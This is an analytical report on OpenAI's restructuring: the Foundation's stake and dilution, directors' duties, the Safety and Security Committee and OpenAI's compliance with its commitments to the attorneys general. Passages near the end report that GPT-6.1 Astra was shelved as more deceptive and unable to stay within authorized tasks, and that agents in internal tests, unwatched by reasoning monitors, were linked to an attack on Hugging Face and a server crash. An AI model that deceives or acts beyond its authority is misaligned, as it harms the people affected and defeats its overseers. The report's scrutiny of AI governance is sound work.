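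The warrant pays only at valuations of roughly $5 trillion or more, so it doesn't change the $1.35 trillion break-even point. It does reduce the shortfall against the Foundation's old claim at the highest valuations. If the caps were fixed, the warrant would have to bring the Foundation another $6.4 trillion to match that claim at a $10 trillion valuation.

**New capital.** If the old structure deterred investors, as OpenAI argued, V would have been smaller without the recapitalization. If OpenAI reaches $3 trillion under the new structure, the Foundation's 26 percent will be worth $780 billion. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth the same amount if OpenAI had reached only $1.78 trillion. In this example, the deal leaves the nonprofit better off if keeping the caps would have reduced OpenAI's eventual value by more than about 40 percent. Luigi Zingales,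 a University of Chicago finance professor quoted in Obsolete, doubted that a cap of 100 times the investment limited OpenAI's fundraising.

### How new shares dilute the stake

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI Group falls whenever the company issues shares to others, an effect called dilution. The March 2026 round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, so its investors received about 14.3 percent of the company. This reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent. One ownership breakdown from 2026 gives 22.5 percent, which is consistent with this arithmetic. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page, gives 25.8 percent. It also lists Microsoft's stake at almost exactly the October 2025 level, so it probably fails to account for dilution from the March round.

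| | Valuation | Foundation's share | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | About 22.3% | About $190 billion |
| Late 2026, if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About 21.9% | About $274 billion |

These estimates ignore shares issued to employees, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage further.

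Selling new shares at a fair price does not make the Foundation poorer, but it reduces the Foundation's share of later gains. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the March money arrived, and 26 percent of that is the same $190 billion. Of each additional $1 trillion in value, the Foundation would now receive about $219 billion instead of $260 billion. It still gains overall if OpenAI uses the new money to grow enough to offset the smaller share.

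Dilution also affects the warrant, because the warrant depends on the share price, not the company's valuation. Since October 2025 the valuation has risen 2.5-fold, but the share price has risen only about 2.1-fold. The share price now has to grow by about 12 percent a year to reach ten times its starting level by October 2040. The warrant is therefore considerably more likely to pay out than it seemed at closing.

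### The price of control

Buyers usually pay extra for a controlling stake in a company because they can replace its managers, change its strategy and direct its profits. This control premium is a poor guide to what OpenAI's nonprofit lost, since a charity cannot lawfully use control to enrich anyone. Control was valuable to the nonprofit because it included powers that have no market price, such as the power to delay a profitable product until it was safe.

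The Foundation also kept some of its control, so a valuer would have to price the difference between running the whole business and choosing its directors. The valuer would also have to allow for the possibility that neither power works well in practice, as Altman's return in 2023 suggests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the new company, according to Obsolete. At the October 2025 valuation, that is $100 billion to $200 billion. Even at the low end, only 6 percent of the company, or $30 billion, would remain of the nonprofit's stake as payment for the profits above the caps. But his range fits OpenAI's December 2024 plan better than the final deal, because under that plan the nonprofit would have given up control completely.

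The nearest thing to a market price is Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025. The bid was about 62 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in its latest completed funding round. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would reportedly have received a stake worth about $30 billion. The directors would have found it hard to defend that as a fair price for giving up control after a public offer more than three times as large.

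Musk's bid is weak evidence of what control was worth. He owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to make the restructuring more expensive whether or not he expected to buy anything. OpenAI's board rejected the bid, and the two sides never negotiated a price. The directors were free to refuse even a generous offer if they thought the sale would harm the mission.

The Foundation's $130 billion stake does not show that the directors got a better deal than Musk had offered. OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled by October, and if Musk's bid had risen in proportion, it would have reached about $310 billion. But Musk wanted the nonprofit's control as well as its claim on profits, whereas the final deal let the Foundation keep the power to choose the company's directors.

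### What advisers and critics concluded

OpenAI's *Our structure* states that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board and that the directors approved the terms unanimously, but it does not name the advisers or give the values they assigned to control and to profits above the caps. Financial advisers in such deals usually judge whether a price falls within a reasonable range, not whether it is the best available. Delaware's decision not to object is better evidence, because the attorney general's investment bank was not working for OpenAI.

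Critics focused on what the nonprofit would lose if OpenAI succeeded. Obsolete reports that Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have transferred more of the public's value to private interests than any other charity. Obsolete used assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek, under which OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. At that value, the profit caps would have limited Microsoft to less than 1 percent and left most of the rest to the nonprofit. After the restructuring, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion.

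Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth worldwide, which are not forecasts, run from $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion, too wide a range to set a price. Obsolete's better argument is that investors pushed to remove caps that only an extraordinary success would have triggered, which suggests they saw a real chance of one. They probably also wanted ordinary shares because those are easier to value and resell, especially before a stock listing.

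### What health insurers paid in the 1990s

State regulators faced a similar problem when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. Regulators at first approved the change without requiring Blue Cross to give anything to charity, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*.

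Blue Cross sold 19.6 percent of WellPoint to the public for $517 million (Los Angeles Times, 1994). At that price, the 80.4 percent it kept was worth about $2.1 billion. After a dispute with state lawmakers, Blue Cross agreed to give $100 million to charity, at $5 million a year for 20 years (Los Angeles Times, *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity*, 1993). The $100 million was less than 5 percent of the value of its stake. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the 20 payments were worth about $53 million in 1993.

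In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charity's assets. Gary Mendoza, the commissioner, refused the $100 million and called it "in no way commensurate" with the value the company had built as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. Regulators eventually required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole stake of about 80 percent to charitable purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Two new health foundations received more than $3.2 billion, 32 times the first offer.

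Most of that increase came about because Blue Cross had offered the $100 million as repayment for its years of tax exemption, while the regulators wanted everything the charity owned. Other states settled for far less. When the Blue Cross plans of Illinois and Texas merged in 1998, a Texas children's health charity received $10 million, according to Managed Care's *Health plan foundations*.

If the regulators had applied the California principle to OpenAI, the nonprofit would have been due the full value of its control and of all profits above the caps. Those rights had never been traded, so they were harder to value than WellPoint, which had a stock price. Blue Cross was also giving up its nonprofit status, while OpenAI's nonprofit kept its own and continued to choose the company's directors. But the Foundation depends heavily on the company it supervises. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's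 *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* notes that much of the Foundation's wealth is on paper, not cash it can give away.

OpenAI's nonprofit also ended up with much more than the first reported figure, but mainly because the company's valuation rose. The $30 billion stake reported for the December 2024 plan would have been about 19 percent of OpenAI at the $157 billion valuation of the time. By October 2025, the same 19 percent would have been worth about $95 billion. The increase from 19 to 26 percent added another $35 billion.

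## To whom do OpenAI's directors owe their duties now?

Most of OpenAI's directors sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and have a different legal duty on each. As directors of the Foundation, they must serve its mission. As directors of OpenAI Group, they must balance the mission against shareholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects, except on safety and security, where they must consider only the mission. They have wide freedom in both roles, because few people can sue them and the law protects most decisions they make honestly and with care.

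### What each board may consider

The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries" (all of humanity), according to the memorandum with the California Attorney General. A Foundation director can support a profitable product, since the Foundation's shares pay for its grants, but the profit has to serve the mission.

OpenAI Group's directors have a looser duty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not rank the three, and it protects directors in several ways:

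- A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- They owe no duty to the people who would benefit from the mission or whom the company affects. Someone who thinks they neglected humanity cannot sue them for it under this section.
- Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. Without a conflict, failing to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware companies can shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

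The exception for safety is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes the main passage, under which directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Directors are not liable for following this rule. Amending any part of Article III requires the Foundation's written consent, so investors cannot remove the exception by themselves.

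Even under the exception, directors can consider more than safety. The certificate defines the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding AI research. It mentions safe development only in the next sentence, as something the company "may" support. A director who expects a new model to speed up medical research can therefore count that in favor of an early release. He could not argue that the shareholders deserve the money, but he could argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission, since it has long held that it must stay at the leading edge of AI to have any influence.

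### A safety delay that costs $2 billion

Suppose testers at OpenAI Group find that a new model can help attackers shut down power grids, and that fixing the problem would delay the release and cost $2 billion in revenue. That is about two weeks of sales at the $50 billion annual rate OpenAI forecast in September 2026.

Management can normally postpone a release on its own. If management wants to go ahead, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require a fix or halt the release. The committee's members act as Foundation directors, so the lost $2 billion matters only if losing it would hurt the mission. The same test applies to OpenAI Group's board if the question reaches it. If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue over the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or replace the company's directors.

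A shareholder who objected to the delay would have a poor case, because directors are not liable for following the safety exception. The shareholder's best argument would be that the safety finding was a pretext, so the directors should have considered shareholders' losses.

If the committee instead approved a dangerous release to protect investors' revenue, an attorney general could sue its members for breaching their duty to the mission. The breach would also be hard to prove, because the members could point to the model's benefits. In its November 2025 assessment, the coalition Not For Private Gain hoped that the attorneys general would require the committee to record its reasons whenever it makes an important decision. Those records would give a court better evidence than the members' later explanations.

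### Advertising in a product

OpenAI Group's managers and board would decide whether to put advertising in a product. They could weigh the revenue, the effect on users' privacy and trust, and the chance to offer free AI to more people, and could lawfully decide either way.

The Foundation would have no veto, since advertising is not among the matters that require its consent. If its directors thought the advertising betrayed the mission, they could replace OpenAI Group's directors, but the new directors would have the same duty to balance. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the whole business and could have refused the advertising.

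A large shareholder could sue the directors for giving profit too much or too little weight, but would have to show that they failed the test in section 365, which is lenient toward directors. An attorney general would have even weaker grounds for a challenge, because the state supervises the Foundation's directors, and no decision about advertising would have to come before them.

This changes if the advertising raises a safety issue. For example, the system might identify which users are lonely or ill, and the model might then steer them toward sponsors' products. The committee could reasonably treat that as a safety matter, but the company's managers could just as easily call it a question of product design.

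### Who decides what counts as safety

The difference between these two decisions depends on the phrase "safety and security issues", which the quoted passage of the certificate does not define. Under the California memorandum, the phrase covers all actions and decisions of the committee's members in that role, so the mission-only rule applies if the committee takes up the advertising system. Otherwise, OpenAI Group's own managers and directors make the first judgment.

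The weakest point in the structure is that the committee can only block what it knows about, and its members are part-time directors who learn about most projects from the company. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the coalition's Tyler Whitmer, describes them as four people who can block releases worth tens of billions of dollars.

Critics disagree about whether OpenAI is more likely to interpret the phrase too broadly or too narrowly. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects probably involve safety issues, so directors could use the exception to put profit aside across much of the business. The coalition is more worried that the company will interpret the phrase narrowly. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase or released the contract that defines the committee's approval right. The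 coalition also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which OpenAI could treat as a safety question or as an ordinary sale.

A narrow interpretation seems the greater risk because it is harder to detect. Investors would quickly notice if directors kept giving up revenue in the name of safety. But if managers never told the committee about a risky project, outsiders might learn of it only after something went wrong.

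OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by defining its terms. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that the company should use its certificate to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. A rule about who makes the final decision would not soon go out of date, as a detailed list might. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board already decides disputes over the Foundation's resources, but OpenAI has not published a similar rule for disputes about whether something is a safety issue.

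An attorney general would also find it difficult to challenge a narrow interpretation of the safety exception. The memorandum commits OpenAI to including the exception in its certificate, which anyone can check, but knowing whether directors follow it takes inside information.

### Directors on both boards

At closing, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, serve on both boards. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards in September, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director not on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI has since appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

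OpenAI, as quoted by Fried and Reiter, says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since the outside directors in 2023 badly misjudged how employees would react to Altman's firing, and directors who also help run the company should know it better. But the Foundation's main power is to judge and replace OpenAI Group's directors, and directors who sit on both boards are likely to be reluctant to remove themselves.

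An honest director who sits on the boards of both OpenAI Group and the Foundation might have to vote for the sale of a large part of the business on one board and against it on the other. On OpenAI Group's board, the director could support the sale because shareholders would get an excellent price and the harm to the mission seemed small. The Foundation would then have to consent, and on its board the same director could consider only whether the sale served the mission.

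The memorandum requires annual training for these directors on their two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to supervise the company. The coalition has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

Even a director with no seat at OpenAI Group has to consider the Foundation's finances. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in the company's shares and in the warrant, whose value depends on the share price in 2040. OpenAI says this directly links the Foundation's resources to the long-term value the company creates. The coalition fears that the warrant could bias the safety committee toward speed. The warrant probably has little effect on decisions about a single release, because a delay of a few weeks would hardly change the share price in 2040. It could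 matter much more if the committee had to consider slowing development for years.

The coalition argues that if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless". It would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

### Who can appoint and remove directors

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and investors have no vote. The Foundation also appoints every director of OpenAI Group. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation keeps a majority of the votes in those elections as long as it owns a single Class N share. Issuing new shares therefore reduces its portion of the profits but not its power to appoint directors.

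The coalition calls the Foundation's right to remove directors "non-exclusive" because Article V of the certificate also lets shareholders, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

Accounts of the certificate differ on which shares count toward the two-thirds. Fried and Reiter count only shares the Foundation does not hold. The coalition describes a vote of all shareholders, in which the Foundation's shares make removal harder.

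The answer affects how much power Microsoft has. At closing, Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI Group, which was more than a third of the shares outside the Foundation. If each share carries one vote, then on either account the other investors and employees could not have removed a director without Microsoft or the Foundation. By March 2026, new shares had reduced Microsoft's stake to about 23 percent, assuming it bought none of them. The other investors and employees then held about 70 percent of the shares that count on Fried and Reiter's account, enough to remove a director by themselves, but about 55 percent on the coalition's account, which was not enough.

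Fried and Reiter doubt that investors' right to remove directors matters much, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with someone else it likes. The coalition expects investors to use the right against directors who care too much about the mission. Investors could do that even without choosing the successor, because a director who wants to keep the seat has a reason not to offend them.

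Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a post on an e-commerce news site, reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. He found that since October 2025, firing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The board that fired Altman in 2023 would have met the new requirement, since all three outside directors voted to fire him. But if Schizer is right, the Foundation can no longer fire a chief executive directly and would have to persuade OpenAI Group's directors to do so, or replace them.

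### Who can sue, and what a listing would change

| Who | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | The Foundation's directors failed the mission, for example by keeping OpenAI Group directors who undermine it | No direct authority over how OpenAI Group's directors strike the balance |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group violated the Foundation's rights, or its directors failed to balance the three interests | Most of those who would decide to sue also sit on OpenAI Group's board |
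| Shareholders with at least 2% of OpenAI Group | The directors failed to balance the three interests | The size of the stake, and the lenient test in section 365 |
| Users and the public | None under section 365 | The directors owe them no duty under it |

The 2 percent threshold comes from section 367 of the Delaware Code. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it, but at a valuation of $1.25 trillion they would need about $25 billion of stock. The Foundation's stake is far above the threshold. Section 367 covers only suits over how directors balance competing interests, so a smaller shareholder might be able to sue over a breach of the safety exception.

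Once OpenAI Group lists its shares, shareholders will need to hold 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At the same valuation, the minimum would fall by a factor of 12,500. Directors could then face lawsuits from hedge funds and from groups of people who want OpenAI to take its mission more seriously, since both could easily afford that much stock. These plaintiffs would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules for shareholder suits and prove that the directors' decision failed the test in section 365, so a listing would probably increase the number of suits more than the number of victories.

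The directors' duties would stay the same after a listing, but it is less certain that the Foundation's powers would. In September 2026 the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep the powers attached to its Class N stock and that the safety committee will keep its contractual rights. The Class N powers look fairly secure, because the Foundation would have to agree to give them up and notify California's attorney general 21 days in advance. The committee's rights are harder to assess without seeing the contract, though the memorandum requires OpenAI to give the attorney general a copy and any material amendments.

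### Do self-appointed guardians protect the mission?

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's structure is dangerous because investors cannot dismiss the Foundation's directors. They call such people guardians, meaning directors who choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little for the mission. A company cannot easily reward them for benefiting humanity because the goal is too open-ended, and investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares have reasons to press for profit.

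Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who answer to nobody and gain nothing from getting the mission right can make reckless decisions. They may cause what the paper calls "double trouble", harming investors and also setting back the mission as they themselves understand it.

The paper gives two examples, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in November 2023. According to the paper, OpenAI's board fired Altman at least partly over safety and nearly destroyed the company. Altman then returned, most of the directors left, and the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety later founded competitors. Fried and Reiter see the same risk today, because the Foundation's directors still control the company and investors can't dismiss them. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, because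 competitors would take whatever profitable business the guardians refused.

OpenAI is a weaker example than Fried and Reiter suggest. The firing put investors at risk, but OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in the share sale planned at the time to $157 billion within a year. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing, so the directors may not have been acting on the safety mission in the way the argument requires. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives. The board also failed because employees could leave for Microsoft, which suggests it had too little power in practice, whatever its formal authority.

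Two cases cannot show how often guardians go wrong, and Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried also discloses a possible bias, since he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper discusses.

The argument for guardians is that without them, a duty to balance has no practical force. In May 2025, before OpenAI had announced the final terms, Not For Private Gain (2025) called a public benefit corporation's obligation to its mission "toothless in practice". Only large shareholders can enforce the obligation, and the coalition knew of no reported case in which any had done so since Delaware passed its public benefit corporation law more than a decade earlier. This is unsurprising, because these shareholders would often lose money if they won.

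Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, has a more favorable view. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes him as calling the public benefit corporation "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond shareholder gains. This corporate form does clearly permit directors to pursue such goals, but much of its durability at OpenAI Group comes from the Foundation's veto over changes to the mission, which an ordinary public benefit corporation would not have.

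Fried and Reiter interpret the balancing duty much as the coalition does. They conclude that it hardly protects investors, because directors may put the mission ahead of profit, while the coalition objects that directors may also do the reverse. Both are right, since the law allows almost any honest balance. How directors use that freedom depends largely on who appoints them, so removing the guardians would leave the mission to directors chosen by investors.

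Appointing more Foundation directors who have no seat at OpenAI Group, and giving them their own staff and lawyers, could reduce both dangers. These directors would have less reason to defer to the company, and better information than the board had in 2023. They would still not answer to investors, but an attorney general can sue them. Fried and Reiter's description of guardians as answerable to "nobody but themselves" therefore goes too far, at least for OpenAI. The possibility of a suit also gives investors some indirect protection, since a reckless decision that ruined the company would destroy most of the charity's assets.

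## Has the nonprofit used its powers since 2025?

When OpenAI completed its recapitalization, it called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Since then, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed new directors to OpenAI Group's board, and the chair of its Safety and Security Committee has testified that the committee delayed some models. OpenAI has not clearly broken any of its promises to the attorneys general, but most of those promises concern contracts, meetings and decisions that it keeps private, so outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach.

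### The commitments one by one

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's record against twenty commitments. It rated five "compliant", eight "presumed compliant" and three "potentially noncompliant". The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. "Presumed" usually meant only that nobody had reported a breach, which is weak evidence of compliance with a promise that outsiders cannot check. The verdicts below are therefore stricter, and they cover events up to early December.

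| Commitment | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | Met | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| The Foundation keeps its Class N stock and its power over directors | Met | It still holds the stock and has appointed new directors |
| Both organizations keep the same mission | Met | No announced change |
| OpenAI Group publishes the Charter | Met | The Charter is on its website |
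| The Foundation's directors serve the mission | Cannot be told | Their reasons are not public |
| The Foundation's charitable assets stay in California | Cannot be told | No known transfer |
| Major changes need the Foundation's written consent | Cannot be told | No known change has needed it |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | Cannot be told | The rule is in the certificate; how directors apply it is not public |
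| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Cannot be told | The contract is not public |
| The committee's chair stays off OpenAI Group's board but may observe it | Met | Zico Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board |
| The committee can require safety measures | Met | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | Cannot be told | New protections, but Florida's attorney general alleges in court that they are inadequate |
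| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Cannot be told | The agreement is not public; no oversight staff are visible |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Met | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Cannot be told | Critics dispute several directors' independence |
| OpenAI Group has conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees | Cannot be told | OpenAI has not published the details |
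| OpenAI Group reports publicly on the mission every year | Cannot be told | No report by early September, and apparently none since |
| Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general | Cannot be told | The meetings are confidential |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Cannot be told | No known change has needed it |
| Directors on both boards take annual training | Cannot be told | No public record |

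Anyone can verify most of the seven commitments that OpenAI has met by checking a website or a list of directors. The coalition rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three others, which cover safety decisions, resources and independent directors. These three would do the most to protect the mission, but checking compliance with them requires private information.

### Delays, a shelved model and a failed test

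The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk v. Altman trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

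In the quoted answer, Kolter did not identify the models, the dates or the risks. The committee could already approve or delay releases before the recapitalization, so one or both formal delays may have come when the nonprofit still managed the whole business. Any delay from that period is not evidence of how the nonprofit has behaved since. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI Group respects the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that barely affected the company.

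In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 28 September). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

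The committee exists to make this kind of decision, and the delay held back a product while OpenAI was trying to raise money. But the explanation came from a company executive and referred to the company's own standards, so it does not establish whether the committee ordered or approved the delay, or had any part in it. If management acted alone, it deserves credit, but the case does not show what the Foundation would do if management wanted to go ahead.

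The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of the committee because it began inside OpenAI's research systems, before any release. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which would not have stopped the internal tests. But it also oversees model development and can require other safety measures, so it could have demanded a pause or better monitoring if it had known about them.

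That would have helped at several moments. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. When the coalition wrote its assessment, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI had said that the committee would oversee the investigation, so the committee may have to judge its own conduct as well as the company's.

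OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 it still did not mention that the committee could require safety measures or stop a deployment. This gave staff little reason to think of the committee. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime.

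### Who sits on the boards

Kolter was the only director who served on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, and OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to have a second. On 9 September, the Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He can observe OpenAI Group's board but has no vote there.

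The commitment's wording leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment satisfies it. California's text refers to a "current" director, a word Delaware's text does not use. If "current" means someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board instead. That interpretation seems unlikely, because the commitment was meant to produce a second director without divided loyalties, and a newcomer can do that at least as well as someone who gives up a seat. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

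Critics object that Christiano's appointment met only the minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. They also suspect it was a public relations move, because OpenAI appointed him seven weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. They may be right about the timing, but Christiano has the technical knowledge to challenge the company's safety claims, and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

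The appointment will limit Christiano's work for the US government. He is a senior adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

It is much less clear that most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent. Altman is the only one who works for the company, so OpenAI passes a narrow test of independence. However, Not For Private Gain found that most directors had business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI industry that could affect their judgment. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, both run companies that OpenAI's website features as customers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These three, Altman, and the two other directors whom watchdogs questioned in 2025 make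 up six of the nine people who sit on both boards.

A customer can supervise OpenAI well, since a bank that relies on its models, for example, has good reason to want them to be safe. But the bank also has reason to want them soon and at a low price. OpenAI Group's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence. OpenAI had not said which directors the board considers independent or what standard it uses.

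In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate a possible conflict of interest in OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. *OpenAI Report Card* dates the contract to about two months after the California memorandum and names Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him all the material facts, so the timing could matter legally. A contract signed after the memorandum would support the critics' case on this point only if OpenAI already knew something material about it in October 2025.

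### The annual report on the mission

OpenAI Group had not published its first annual report on the mission by early September 2026, and it does not seem to have done so by early December. If the report was due within a year of the recapitalization and had still not appeared by December, it was more than a month late.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had delayed models, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and how much money and staff it had. It also asked how directors on both boards had handled actual conflicts between their two roles.

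The commitment does not clearly require any of this. OpenAI could probably satisfy it with a report about useful products and charitable grants, and the coalition expected grants to feature prominently. Such a report would be of little use for judging whether the Foundation supervises the company.

### Staff and money

The OpenAI Foundation has more money than it has so far found ways to use. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience (helping society withstand the risks of AI) and community programs. Part of that money counts toward the $25 billion that OpenAI pledged in October 2025 for curing diseases and AI resilience.

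| | Amount | Share of about $200 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending in the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.5% |
| What a private foundation of that size would have to pay out | About $10 billion a year | 5% |
| Total pledge, with no announced timetable in October 2025 | $25 billion | 12.5% |

At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfill, even if all the spending counted toward it. The comparison with private foundations is a little unfair, because the 5 percent rule does not apply to public charities like the Foundation. A new organization also needs time to find good projects, and most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that are not yet publicly traded.

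But OpenAI's own expectations are a reason for the nonprofit to spend quickly. Taylor presented the recapitalization as a way to give the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. Altman later said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, nearly all the money will still be unspent by then.

The Foundation has hired well-qualified people to lead its grantmaking. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science funder, runs life sciences. As of early September, it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was supervising OpenAI Group full time. The committee therefore still seems to rely on what the company's employees tell it.

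According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Members of those teams may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, but frequent reorganizations make it harder for part-time directors to know whom to ask.

Trial testimony by Taylor, the Foundation's chairman, suggests that he thinks of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety". This was a reasonable answer to a question about research, but in the answer the coalition quotes, he did not mention that the attorneys general left the final decision on safety with a committee of the Foundation.

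The Foundation's spending can also show whether it puts its own interests ahead of the company's. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company's investors money.

A much larger sum could depend on OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI had not explained whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing owners, including the Foundation. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all owners would bear the cost, and the Foundation's part would be about $14 billion. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would bear the whole cost.

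### What the attorneys general did after the agent incidents

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena on the company. California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group two weeks later.

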